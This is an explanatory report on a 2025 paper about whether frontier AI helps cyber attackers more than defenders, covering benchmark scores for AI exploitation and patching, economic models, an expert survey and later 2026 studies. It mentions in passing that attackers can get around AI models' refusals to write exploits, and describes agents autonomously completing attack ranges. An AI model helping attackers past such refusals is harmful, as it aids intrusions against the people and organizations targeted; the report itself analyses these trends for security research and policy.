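# Yujin Potter and co-authors on whether frontier AI favors cyber attackers

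## What the paper claims and the evidence it gathered

In the 2025 paper *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and colleagues predict that advanced AI will likely benefit cyber attackers more than defenders in the short term. They add that defenders could eventually benefit more if AI developers, system builders and security teams coordinate their efforts to make that happen.

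Potter and Guo are joint first authors. In early 2025 Potter was a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley with a doctorate from KAIST, a South Korean technical university. The profile *Yujin Potter*, from the research institute ACTION, listed AI alignment, game theory and blockchain among Potter's subjects. Guo works at UC Santa Barbara, and co-author Dawn Song is a professor of computer security at Berkeley. The paper has also been read by people working on policy. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) cites it for the more hopeful half of its argument, about the speed, scale and consistency that AI could bring to defense.

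In the paper, "frontier AI" means advanced foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and the AI agents built on them. An AI agent is a system that lets a model plan steps and use software tools to carry out a task, such as reading a program's source code for a flaw and then running the program to check whether the flaw is real. The paper is about how frontier AI affects the offense–defense balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

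Potter and co-authors judge attacks by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Phishing is decades old, for example, so they count only the increase in the number or persuasiveness of phishing emails that AI brings about. This standard is hard to meet because it requires some idea of what would have happened without AI, and much of the paper's evidence doesn't meet it.

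The paper began mostly as argument and added more measurement during 2025. The April versions contain a framework for sorting risks, the arguments for the prediction, and an economic model of attack and defense. In October the team added a survey of experts, and two co-authors from Google joined. In November it added its own tests of AI agents.

### The literature review

In a November 2025 talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song said that an attack goes through many stages, so assessing how AI affects the balance between attackers and defenders requires looking at each stage on both sides. For attacks on computer systems, the team used the "cyber kill chain", a standard description of an intrusion in seven steps. Defense has five steps, ending with remediation, which means developing a patch for a vulnerability and then deploying it on the systems in use.

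For the October version, the team selected 183 works from more than 500 and gathered 34 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. It then gave each step one of four grades. From lowest to highest, they are "no demonstrated effect", effects demonstrated only in research papers, a few early real-world cases, and large-scale real-world use.

| Step | What happens in it | AI use that the 2025 review found |
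|---|---|---|
| Attack 1: reconnaissance | Attackers gather information about a target | Research, and some real attacks |
| Attack 2: weaponization | They prepare malicious software or a way to exploit a flaw | Research; real cases mostly of simple attacks |
| Attack 3–5: delivery, exploitation, installation | They get in and gain a foothold | Real cases of getting in and installing; research only on staying in |
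| Attack 6: command and control | They steer the system from outside and widen their access | Mostly research; a few real reports of stolen credentials |
| Attack 7: action on objectives | They steal data, disrupt services or take money | Large-scale real-world use |
| Defense 1: proactive testing | Defenders look for flaws before attackers do | Real cases, but no evidence of large-scale adoption |
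| Defense 2: attack detection | They spot malicious activity as it happens | Real use against malware and intrusions |
| Defense 3: triage and forensics | They reproduce a flaw and find its cause | Mostly research |
| Defense 4: remediation development | They write a fix | Research, and limited real use |
| Defense 5: remediation deployment | They install the fix on working systems | No specific work |

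The grades measure how far use has spread, not how much damage attackers did or how much trouble defenders avoided. A few early cases are enough to raise a step from the second tier to the third. In the April grading, proactive testing by defenders is on the same tier as reconnaissance and weaponization by attackers. The gap between the two sides therefore comes from the last attack step, the late defense steps, and attacks on people, which the team graded separately.

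Attacks on people are where Potter and co-authors found the most large-scale use. In Hong Kong, criminals used deepfake video to impersonate a chief financial officer on a call and stole $25 million. Underground sellers offered a chatbot built for fraud at $200 a month. There is also some proper comparative evidence here. Studies from 2023 and mid-2024 found that AI-written phishing worked less well than phishing by humans, while more recent research found that automated phishing matches human experts. That is close to what the marginal-risk standard asks for, since the human-written messages stand in for the world without AI. (Matching an expert matters because the machine can write to far more people.)

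The growth statistics are much weaker. The paper cites a 135% increase in advanced social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money or access, but that is the change from January to February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. It also cites a 260% rise in voice phishing between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. The paper doesn't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't in either figure.

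The same problem affects the top grade for the last step of system attacks. Part of the support comes from CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software, which reported a 110% rise in attacks aimed at cloud services and a 75% rise in intrusions. Potter and co-authors count these as AI-enhanced attacks, but a rise in intrusions could have many causes, and a security vendor has a commercial interest in making threats look large. In the April version, they acknowledge that most incident reports disclose only the final damage and not the procedure, which hides whatever AI contributed. This grade looks like the least well supported on the attack side, while the evidence on deepfakes and phishing is stronger.

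On defense, the review found the most AI use in testing and detection and the least in remediation. AI had successfully written some fixes. In AIxCC, for example, a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA ran for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, one system patched a bug in the widely used database SQLite. The team found no examples of AI deploying fixes.

### Benchmark scores in 2025

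Potter and co-authors use benchmarks to measure what AI can do at each step. They say that attack steps three to seven in particular lack good benchmarks. Most of the scores therefore concern finding, exploiting and patching software flaws.

One source is BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. An agent may have to detect a new flaw, exploit one that it already has details of, or patch one without breaking the system. The October version gives a top exploitation score of 67.5% and a patching score above 90%. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), the page from the research center behind the benchmark, has the scores for individual agents:

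| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agents | 40–67.5% | 45–60% |

These results are in some tension with a claim that AI is better at offense. The best patching score is higher than the best exploitation score, and the two commercial coding agents score much higher on patching than on exploitation. The custom agents score about the same on both.

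That result should be read with caution. Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex CLI, includes refusals of offensive tasks among the explanations for the gap. An agent that declines to write an exploit scores zero on the task, whatever its ability, and the April version cites research showing that attackers can get around such refusals. The patching task also gives agents the details of the flaw. In the original May 2025 results, the best agent succeeded 5% of the time when it had to detect a new flaw itself. Remediation also requires getting a working patch onto thousands of machines, which BountyBench doesn't measure and where the review found no AI help. The benchmark is therefore evidence against a general offensive lead in capability, but it doesn't test the argument about deployment.

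The October version also gives a patching figure below 30% from SecCodePLT, a benchmark for the security of AI-written code. Since another test gave 90%, it is hard to say how good 2025 agents were at patching in general.

CyberGym, from Song's group at Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best score in the October version is 17.9%, by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, though GPT-5 reached 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting.

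### What the scores look like in 2026

CyberGym has since gone from hard to nearly solved. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, lists scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The security company TrendAI reports that by August its own system led the leaderboard at 97.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. TrendAI says the other leading systems use the same frontier models, and attributes the difference in scores to the engineering around the models.

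These numbers aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. Tech Jack Solutions notes that the 2025 results come from a subset of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on all 1,507. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the difference in sampling is very unlikely to explain a rise from around 20% to above 80%.

A high CyberGym score is evidence that AI has become much better at triggering software flaws, but it doesn't establish who gains, because both attackers and defenders want that skill. Triggering a flaw is a first step toward exploiting it, and it also lets a defender confirm that a bug report is genuine. Defenders can use a full exploit too, to test whether a fix worked, as *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, explains.

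Writing a working exploit remains harder. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 flaws in software that includes the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%). More time helps the strongest models a lot. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes a comparison in which raising the limit from two hours to six increased Mythos Preview's successes from 127 to 204, with no clear plateau, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stalled near 15 within half an hour. A success rate from a two-hour test is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with more time could do.

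ExploitGym also bears on the agent tests that Potter and co-authors added in November 2025. They ran widely used agents on security benchmarks and reported in their abstract that the agents struggled to plan flexibly and to use specialist tools for complex security analysis. They described these abilities as especially important for defense, so the result was a reason to expect defense to lag. That result already seems out of date, because some agents in ExploitGym showed both abilities, though they were attacking. These agents concluded that the flaw they were given wasn't exploitable and looked for another. They audited the source code, and some even ran fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail.

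AI agents have also improved at carrying out attacks from start to finish. In 2025 the review found only early research on such agents. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one range and 3 of 10 on the other, which no model had completed before.

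Skeptics who think the alarm about Mythos went too far point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). That is a fair objection to treating one model as unique, but it isn't reassuring about the general trend, because it means that two companies had reached roughly the same level.

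Defensive scores have risen too. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, tested five agent systems on finding and then fixing 51 flaws from the AIxCC competition. The systems found between 45% and 92% of the flaws and fixed between 70% and 94% of the ones they found. Fixing was cheaper than finding, at $0.12 to $1.19 per attempt in model fees compared with $1.09 to $10.91. In 2025, AI was making progress on finding flaws but much less on fixing them. That is no longer true of developing patches, at least when someone else has set up the environment and the tests.

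Some of those patches are probably worse than they look. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a September 2026 study by Shen and colleagues of AI-written fixes. Many evaluations count a fix as successful if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. Shen and colleagues found that this method overstates success by a factor of 1.83 on average, and that about one fix in four was a patch the model had memorized. If that factor applied to a score of 90%, the true figure would be 49%. The factor doesn't carry over directly to BountyBench, which also checks that the system still works after the fix, but it is good reason to be cautious about patching scores in general.

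### What published evidence can miss

Potter and co-authors conclude from their review that AI has so far had less influence on defense than on offense. But they could only count what people had published, and attacks and defenses become public in different ways. Victims notice a successful attack, and security companies write about it. A software company that uses AI to fix bugs before release has little reason to tell anyone, and a bank that uses it to sort security alerts has even less. Installing patches is routine internal work, so the lack of papers about using AI for it is fairly weak evidence that nobody was doing so. Attackers keep their methods quiet too, so the review must undercount both sides, and it's not clear which it undercounts more.

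Project Glasswing provides rare evidence of defensive use inside companies. In 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Mythos Preview to search for flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared those firms' public vulnerability disclosures with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and disclosed about 150% more high-impact vulnerabilities. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in those firms' code and turned to other companies' software.

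This evidence shows that in-house use of AI can have a large effect, and that outsiders may see the effect only because companies publish the flaws they find in released products. Flaws fixed before release never appear in such data. The evidence can't show what defenders were doing with weaker models in 2025, and few organizations have the staff or money of the firms in the study.

Mosk also found that the firms with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they had many more to fix. That is encouraging, but there is less evidence about how quickly customers install the patches. A patch protects customers only once they install it, and until then an attacker can study it to learn where the flaw was. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a 2026 commentary, still describes remediation as lagging behind AI-assisted discovery.

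## Why AI would help attackers first

Potter and co-authors argue mostly that attackers can put the same AI abilities to use sooner than defenders can. They don't argue that AI is simply better at attacking than at defending. Their support, which varies a lot in quality, consists of a point about dual use, three asymmetries between the two sides, a hypothesis about bug-finding and an economic model.

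### Abilities that serve both sides

An "equivalence class" is the paper's term for a defensive capability that also serves attackers. The clearest example is vulnerability detection. A defender can have AI read a program's source code to find flaws to fix, and an attacker can run the same tool on the same code to find possible ways in. Triggering a flaw, the skill that CyberGym measures, also serves both sides. The review covers reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code, as both an attack and a defense capability. It helps defenders trace the cause of an incident and helps attackers find flaws in software whose source code is private.

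Potter and co-authors infer that work on defensive AI lowers attackers' costs, because attackers can reuse tools that somebody else paid to develop. That seems right, but a tool that finds flaws can help both sides, so the prediction that AI would help attackers first also needs a premise about who gains more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, concludes only that this dual use makes it uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

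Dual use could even favor defenders. A software company can search its own code for flaws before release, when attackers don't have the program yet, and a fix made then protects every customer. So the equivalence classes are a good reply to anyone who hopes to help only defenders by building only defensive tools, but the claim that attackers gain more depends almost entirely on the asymmetries.

### Three asymmetries

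Potter and co-authors argue that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI much better than defenders can, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. If an AI-written exploit fails, the attacker adjusts it and tries again. When a detection system fails, a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work, and a single missed attack can compromise the whole defense. An automatic patch can break the software, so a person has to check it before anyone installs it.

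An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying many systems. If an attack works 4% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it on 100 systems has a 98% chance of getting into at least one.

But "one success" is misleading, because an attacker has to get through all seven steps of the kill chain. With an 80% chance at each step and no second tries, the whole attack would succeed only 21% of the time. Attempts also leave traces, and a failed one can alert the defender or expose a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it) that took months to find.

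Potter and co-authors concede part of this. They say that attackers' advantage can be reduced by layered defenses, memory safety (which rules out a large class of programming errors), and privilege separation (which limits what an intruder can do from any one part of a system), but that the full benefit will probably take time. *ExploitGym* gives their concession some support. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced their exploits there with standard defenses turned off, and turning the defenses on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

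There is also evidence that AI's mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes plausible but false security reports that a model writes in seconds and an expert needs hours or days to review. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws inside supposed bug fixes. In that research, the attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defense, and automated defenses caught only about 62% of cases.

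A defender who stops one attack hasn't necessarily fixed the vulnerability. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) found that after a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some of those intervals captured unfinished work, and the intervals weren't independent of each other, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished patches.

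**Fixes are slow and costly to deploy.** Even with a good patch, an organization has to test it, resolve conflicts with other software, install it everywhere and check that everything still works. Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to target anyone who hasn't installed it. Some old systems never get a patch. The April version cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy fixes. Song repeated the number as an estimate in the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*.

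The hospital figure supports the argument less than it appears to. It covers one sector, where equipment is often old and hard to take out of service, and a few devices that go unpatched for years can raise an average. More importantly, hospitals were slow to patch before AI, and under the paper's own marginal-risk standard, only the exposure that AI adds counts.

Suppose that attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published patch into an exploit, and AI cuts this to one day (both numbers are made up). A hospital that patches after 471 days goes from 441 days of exposure to 470, an increase of 7%. A company that patches after 35 days goes from 5 days of exposure to 34, nearly seven times as long. So faster exploits do the most harm to defenders who used to be quick enough. AI endangers the hospital in a different way, by making it easy to exploit flaws that attackers wouldn't have bothered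 with before.

Even if defenders speed up as much as attackers, they could see much more damage. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue. New flaws arrive, and each one leaves when a defender fixes it or an attacker exploits it. In an example where AI makes the attack side four times as fast and defenders don't use it, the expected number of open flaws grows substantially. If every rate went up fourfold, including the rate of fixing, the average queue would stay the same length, because flaws would both arrive and leave four times as fast. But attackers would exploit four times as many flaws per year.

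The paper's remaining asymmetry is that attackers care most about scale and defenders about reliability. AI is best at reducing the human labor in a task. An attack that fails on one system may work on another, and some attackers target thousands or millions at once, as the operators of the Mirai botnet did with hijacked devices.

AI also makes small targets worth attacking by reducing the labor an attack requires. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), which cites Potter and co-authors, points to the many niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because attacking them took too much manual effort. This is a good example of marginal risk, since that effort was protecting those systems.

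Defenders can't easily trust a malware detector that gives no reason for its verdicts and fails unpredictably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance. This makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt them, while attackers face no such constraint.

The asymmetry applies best to mass attacks and to defenses that act automatically on live systems. A criminal who sends a million phishing emails can tolerate a 99% failure rate, but a spy who wants to stay unnoticed in a ministry's network needs reliability about as much as the defenders do. Some defensive work also tolerates errors quite well. A false lead in a search for bugs wastes someone's time but doesn't take down a working system.

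The prediction also applies better to small defenders than to large ones, so it could easily hold for a rural clinic but not for Google in the same year. Potter and co-authors note that large organizations typically have far more computing power and expertise than individual attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, describes under-resourced organizations with legacy systems, which face stronger attackers and can't absorb AI defenses.

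### Do the two sides find different bugs?

AI output is partly random, so attackers and defenders who search the same program might find different flaws. Defenders would then fix one set while attackers exploited another. Potter and co-authors present this as a hypothesis, without data. In April they wrote that it could happen even when defenders invest more in the search, but they left that clause out of a later version.

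Whether this matters depends on how many of the same flaws attackers and defenders find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker finds 10 of them while a defender finds 50. If their finds are independent, the attacker ends up with about five flaws that the defender missed. If both find the easiest flaws first, the defender also finds all 10 of the attacker's flaws.

Randomness alone doesn't clearly favor attackers, because a defender can repeat the search. If each run were independent, five runs would find 97% of the flaws, and an attacker who also ran five searches would find about one that the defender had missed. The hypothesis is more troubling for software with a huge number of flaws, or for defenders who can run only one search.

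The evidence since then is indirect, and it leans toward overlap:

- *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that when one model could patch a real vulnerability, several others usually could too. Very few patches came from one model alone. Agreement was much lower on 41 artificial variants, which the models mostly failed to fix. This is about patching rather than finding, and the models may have seen the real flaws in training.
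- *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 100 runs by each of four models against the same system. All four reached their first exploit after about 30 seconds, but they differed in what they did with stolen credentials. Two of them reused credentials on another service in 57% and 49% of runs, and the other two never did.
- Mosk's study of Project Glasswing comes closest to the real question. If outside researchers had been finding a different set of bugs, the companies' own search should have made little difference to them, but their reports fell by about half. Some outsiders may have left because they expected to find less, but that expectation also assumes overlap.

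This makes the hypothesis a weak reason for the prediction. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because bug hunters who work for rewards aren't the same as attackers.

### The economic model

An appendix in the April version states the economic argument mathematically. A target has value V, the attack costs C_A, the defense costs C_D, and the attack succeeds with probability p. The attacker's average payoff is pV − C_A and the defender's is −pV − C_D. An attack is worth launching when p is greater than C_A/V.

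An attack with a 4% chance of success on a target worth $1,000,000 brings in $40,000 on average. If the attack costs $50,000, the attacker loses $10,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000 and the chance of success stays the same, the attacker gains $30,000 on average, so the same target becomes worth attacking. This part of the argument is convincing.

It doesn't show that attackers gain more than defenders, though, since AI can make defense cheaper too. The appendix bases that claim on the assumption that an extra dollar of attack raises p by more than an extra dollar of defense lowers it. If this inequality holds, p goes up when both sides spend more. Potter and co-authors call the inequality likely at an early stage because of the asymmetries, but they don't derive or measure it, even though it is what the model would need to show.

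The inequality also has surprisingly little to do with AI. The appendix makes p directly proportional to C_A and inversely proportional to C_D. The simplest formula that fits is p = k·C_A/C_D, where k stands for how effective attack spending is. The calculation from here on isn't in the paper:

- An extra dollar of attack raises p by k/C_D.
- An extra dollar of defense lowers p by k·C_A/C_D².
- The attack effect is larger whenever C_D is greater than C_A.

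The inequality holds whenever the defender spends more than the attacker, with or without AI. Better attack technology would raise k, but k cancels out of the comparison.

The effect of "more effort" also depends on whether both sides increase their spending by the same amount or by the same proportion. If the attacker spends $10,000, the defender spends $100,000, and k is 0.4, then p is 4%. Adding $10,000 to each side's spending raises p to 7.3%, while doubling each side's spending leaves it at 4%.

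The appendix also makes the odd assumption that an undefended target loses all of V. It would then be rational to spend $900,000 to protect a $1,000,000 asset if this reduced the risk to 4%. But if the risk without any defense were 20%, the expected loss would be $200,000, and nobody should pay $900,000 to avoid it. Correcting this would make defenders give up sooner than they do in the model, so the assumption doesn't bias the result toward attackers, but it does make the model a poor guide to when defenders would actually withdraw.

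*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a newer model that is more favorable to defenders. The defender invests first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw that both are racing to find. The attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate exceeds vr/c_A, where v is the value of a compromise to the attacker, r is the efficiency of the attacker's search and c_A is the cost of search effort.

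Suppose that AI makes the attacker's search, the defender's search and the defender's repairs all four times as fast. (This application isn't in the paper either.) The threshold goes up by a factor of 4, but the defender's product goes up by a factor of 16, so deterrence gets easier. If repairs don't speed up, both go up by a factor of 4 and AI makes no difference to deterrence. If attackers' effort also gets cheaper, they gain an advantage. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up repair, which is the asymmetry that the hospital figure was meant to illustrate.

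### Attack and defense in the same contest

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI favors attackers, and they name the paper by Potter and co-authors among the analyses they challenge. They ran 23 contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4.

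| Result | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, defenders did better than attackers, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0193). By the two stricter standards, the attackers' rate is slightly higher, but neither difference is significant. Balassone and colleagues describe these results as near-parity and as evidence against an inevitable attacker advantage.

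That is a generous reading of a small study. For the strictest standard, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defender lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 30, so the result can't rule out a large attacker advantage. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU cybersecurity law that discusses the same agent software, goes further and calls the result "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway", which the data don't establish.

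The setup also favored defenders in one respect, because they began with full administrator access to their machine while attackers had only an address. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software used in the test, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it.

Part of the result supports Potter and co-authors, who argue that reliability problems hold back defensive AI. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available.

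The most important reply is that these contests leave out slow patch deployment. A contest defender has only one machine to protect and installs the fix there as soon as it is written. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their contests don't directly reflect long patch timelines, and they suggest that future tests add staged patching and software conflicts. Their study is therefore some evidence about whether AI is better at breaking in or at fixing things under time pressure, but it has almost no bearing on the 471 days.

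Newer models also show no consistent advantage for attack or repair. Heldt and colleagues gave agents matching attack and repair tasks in five software environments. The flaws were nonpublic, so the agents couldn't rely on published solutions. Agents scored higher on attack in three environments and on repair in two, but the scoring rules for the two roles differ, so small gaps are hard to interpret.

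They also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |

GPT-5.3-Codex seems better at repair than at attack, although the difference is statistically inconclusive. More worryingly, GPT-5.5, running in the same agent software, succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only 3 more repairs, even though it could have gained 34. This is only one pair of models, but it is the pattern one would expect if AI progress were helping attackers first.

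## How long the advantage was expected to last

Potter and co-authors expected attackers to gain more at first and the balance to shift gradually toward defenders in the long run. They gave no date for the shift and wrote only that it "may" happen. The experts they surveyed expected, on average, that AI would help both sides about equally ten years after the survey.

Potter and co-authors argue that attackers gain an advantage when AI improves quickly, because attackers can use a new ability right away while defenders need time to install fixes. Each large jump in capability could start the "short term" again, as with the rise in CyberGym scores from around 20% to above 80% within about a year. The "short term" therefore has no fixed length, and its end is hard to date.

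### What could turn the balance

The paper names five forces that could help defenders later. The most important is probably continual bug-finding. As defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, fewer remain, and attackers need more resources to find one. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had already argued in 2019 that growing investment on both sides can favor attackers at first and defenders later.

A toy calculation, which isn't in either paper, shows how that can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and AI gives the attacker and the defender the same chance q of finding each one, independently. On average, the attacker finds 100 × q × (1 − q) flaws that the defender misses. If customers install only half of the fixes, the average customer is exposed to 100 × q × (1 − q/2) flaws that the attacker knows about.

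| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if customers install every fix | Usable flaws if they install half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If every fix is installed, better AI for everyone helps attackers up to a point and then hurts them, but if only half are installed, it never starts to hurt them. So whether the attackers' advantage is temporary depends at least as much on how many fixes get installed as on how good AI gets at finding bugs.

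How long the advantage lasts also depends on who is defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, points out that defenders benefit from growing investment only if they invest themselves. The largest technology companies do because their business depends on it, but many other organizations don't. The balance could therefore shift toward some defenders years earlier than others, and might never shift toward a few. New flaws can also replace those that are fixed. The National Academies warn that hastily deployed AI tools may create vulnerabilities in the systems they are supposed to protect.

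The second force is automated patching. Potter and co-authors expect defenders to have AI write patches instead of writing them by hand, with automated checks that the patches work. This would shorten the time it takes to produce a fix more than the time it takes a hospital, for example, to install it, although reliable checks should make people less afraid of installing.

Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property, could help defenders more. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, and the dual-use problem mostly doesn't apply because attackers can't do much with a proof that a flaw doesn't exist. The obstacle has been labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took specialists tens of person-years, and a software update can mean rewriting the proofs. AI that writes proofs would remove much of that work. But a proof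 covers only the property that someone specified, and it doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Old software would also have to be verified or replaced, which is slow.

The other two forces are priority access to new models for defenders, which helps only until attackers have something comparable, and stronger law enforcement. In the paper's economic model, a risk of punishment works like an extra cost. A 4% chance of a $1,000,000 penalty would turn the $30,000 average gain in the earlier example into a $10,000 loss. Law enforcement looks like the weakest of the five forces, because Potter and co-authors offer no evidence that attackers' chance of getting caught is rising, and hackers who work for a government have little to fear from foreign police.

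### The expert survey

The team surveyed AI and security experts between April and July 2025. It used snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know. Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 finished it and 35 answered the question about the future balance.

Respondents rated AI's current effectiveness at 3.2 out of 5 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. The gap was much wider for attacks on people, with ratings of 3.7 for attacking and 2.4 for defending. That fits the literature review, where deepfakes and phishing were the best-documented harms.

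For the balance question, they gave a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means only attackers benefit from AI, 50 means both sides benefit equally, and 100 means only defenders benefit.

| Period | Mean score | Standard deviation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | 26 to 43 |
| Next 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | 36 to 51 |
| Next 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | 41 to 59 |

The intervals were calculated for this report from the standard deviations and the 35 answers, and don't appear in the paper. The calculation assumes a random sample, which the respondents weren't. Even with that generous assumption, only the two-year result excludes parity. The five-year result leans toward attackers but is compatible with no advantage for either side.

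The paper also expresses the two-year result as 31.7%, which is its distance from parity as a share of 50. Calculating (50 − 34.2)/50 gives 31.6%, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding. The figure doesn't mean that attacks will rise by 31.7% or succeed 31.7% more often.

The experts disagreed widely about who would have the advantage in ten years. Their mean answer was 49.8, which is close to parity, but the standard deviation was 26. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29. Some respondents expected a large attacker advantage and others expected a large defender advantage, and these answers roughly cancel out in the mean.

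The experts also disagreed about the near future, with about 29% of them, or around ten people, expecting AI to favor defenders within two years. One argued that most attacks exploit basic weaknesses, and that AI can make basic defenses widely available by filtering phishing emails, patching known flaws and correcting bad configurations. This is a good objection to the prediction that AI will favor attackers, because it applies best to small organizations, which otherwise seem to have the most to lose.

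The survey's wording leaves some doubt about what the scores mean, because it asked about the balance "within the next" two, five or ten years. Potter and co-authors treat the answers as points on a path that reaches parity at year ten, but respondents could have been averaging over each whole period. If they all did, the same average scores would imply a score of about 50 for years three to five and 56 for years six to ten, so the attackers' advantage would last only about two years. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) The paper's reading seems more natural, but the survey answers don't show which reading is right, and the two differ by several years.

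Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to carry out particular tasks without human help. On a scale where 2 means "in the next two years" and 3 means "in 3–5 years", the average was 2.3 for attacks on systems and 2.8 for defenses. This gap is statistically significant, but the tasks weren't equally demanding. One attack task was to find vulnerabilities in an endpoint such as a web server. The matching defense tasks were to detect *most* vulnerabilities, with few false alarms and few misses, and to find the root cause of *all* of them. Defenders may need to meet that higher standard in practice, but the asymmetry that the answers seem to confirm is partly built into the questions.

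Of the 43 surveyed experts who stated their experience in cybersecurity, 22 had three years or less and 14 had more than ten. The survey used snowball sampling, which tends to reach people who know each other and may think alike, and the reason respondents most often gave for an attacker advantage was the same asymmetry that the paper argues for. So the survey is decent evidence that this view was common in the researchers' professional circle in 2025, but weak independent support for the prediction.

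### What other assessments expected

*Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 report by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the sequence almost the other way round. It concludes that AI had on balance helped defenders so far and might favor attackers in future. It contradicts Potter and co-authors less than this suggests, because the two works consider different kinds of AI. The past tools that CNAS has in mind are mostly cheap to run and let defenders respond to attacks at scale, while Potter and co-authors are concerned with foundation models and agents. Both expect frontier AI to be the kind of AI that could help attackers.

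CNAS gives three reasons for a reversal: the cost of running the best models, the automation of entire attacks, and reliability problems that hurt defenders more. If a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per program (an invented figure), an organization with 500 programs has to pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick one and pay $10,000. The attacker's cost advantage might not fade with time, because the best models could stay expensive. A software company can greatly reduce the cost to defenders by searching its product once for all its customers, but an organization that runs custom software has nobody to share the cost with.

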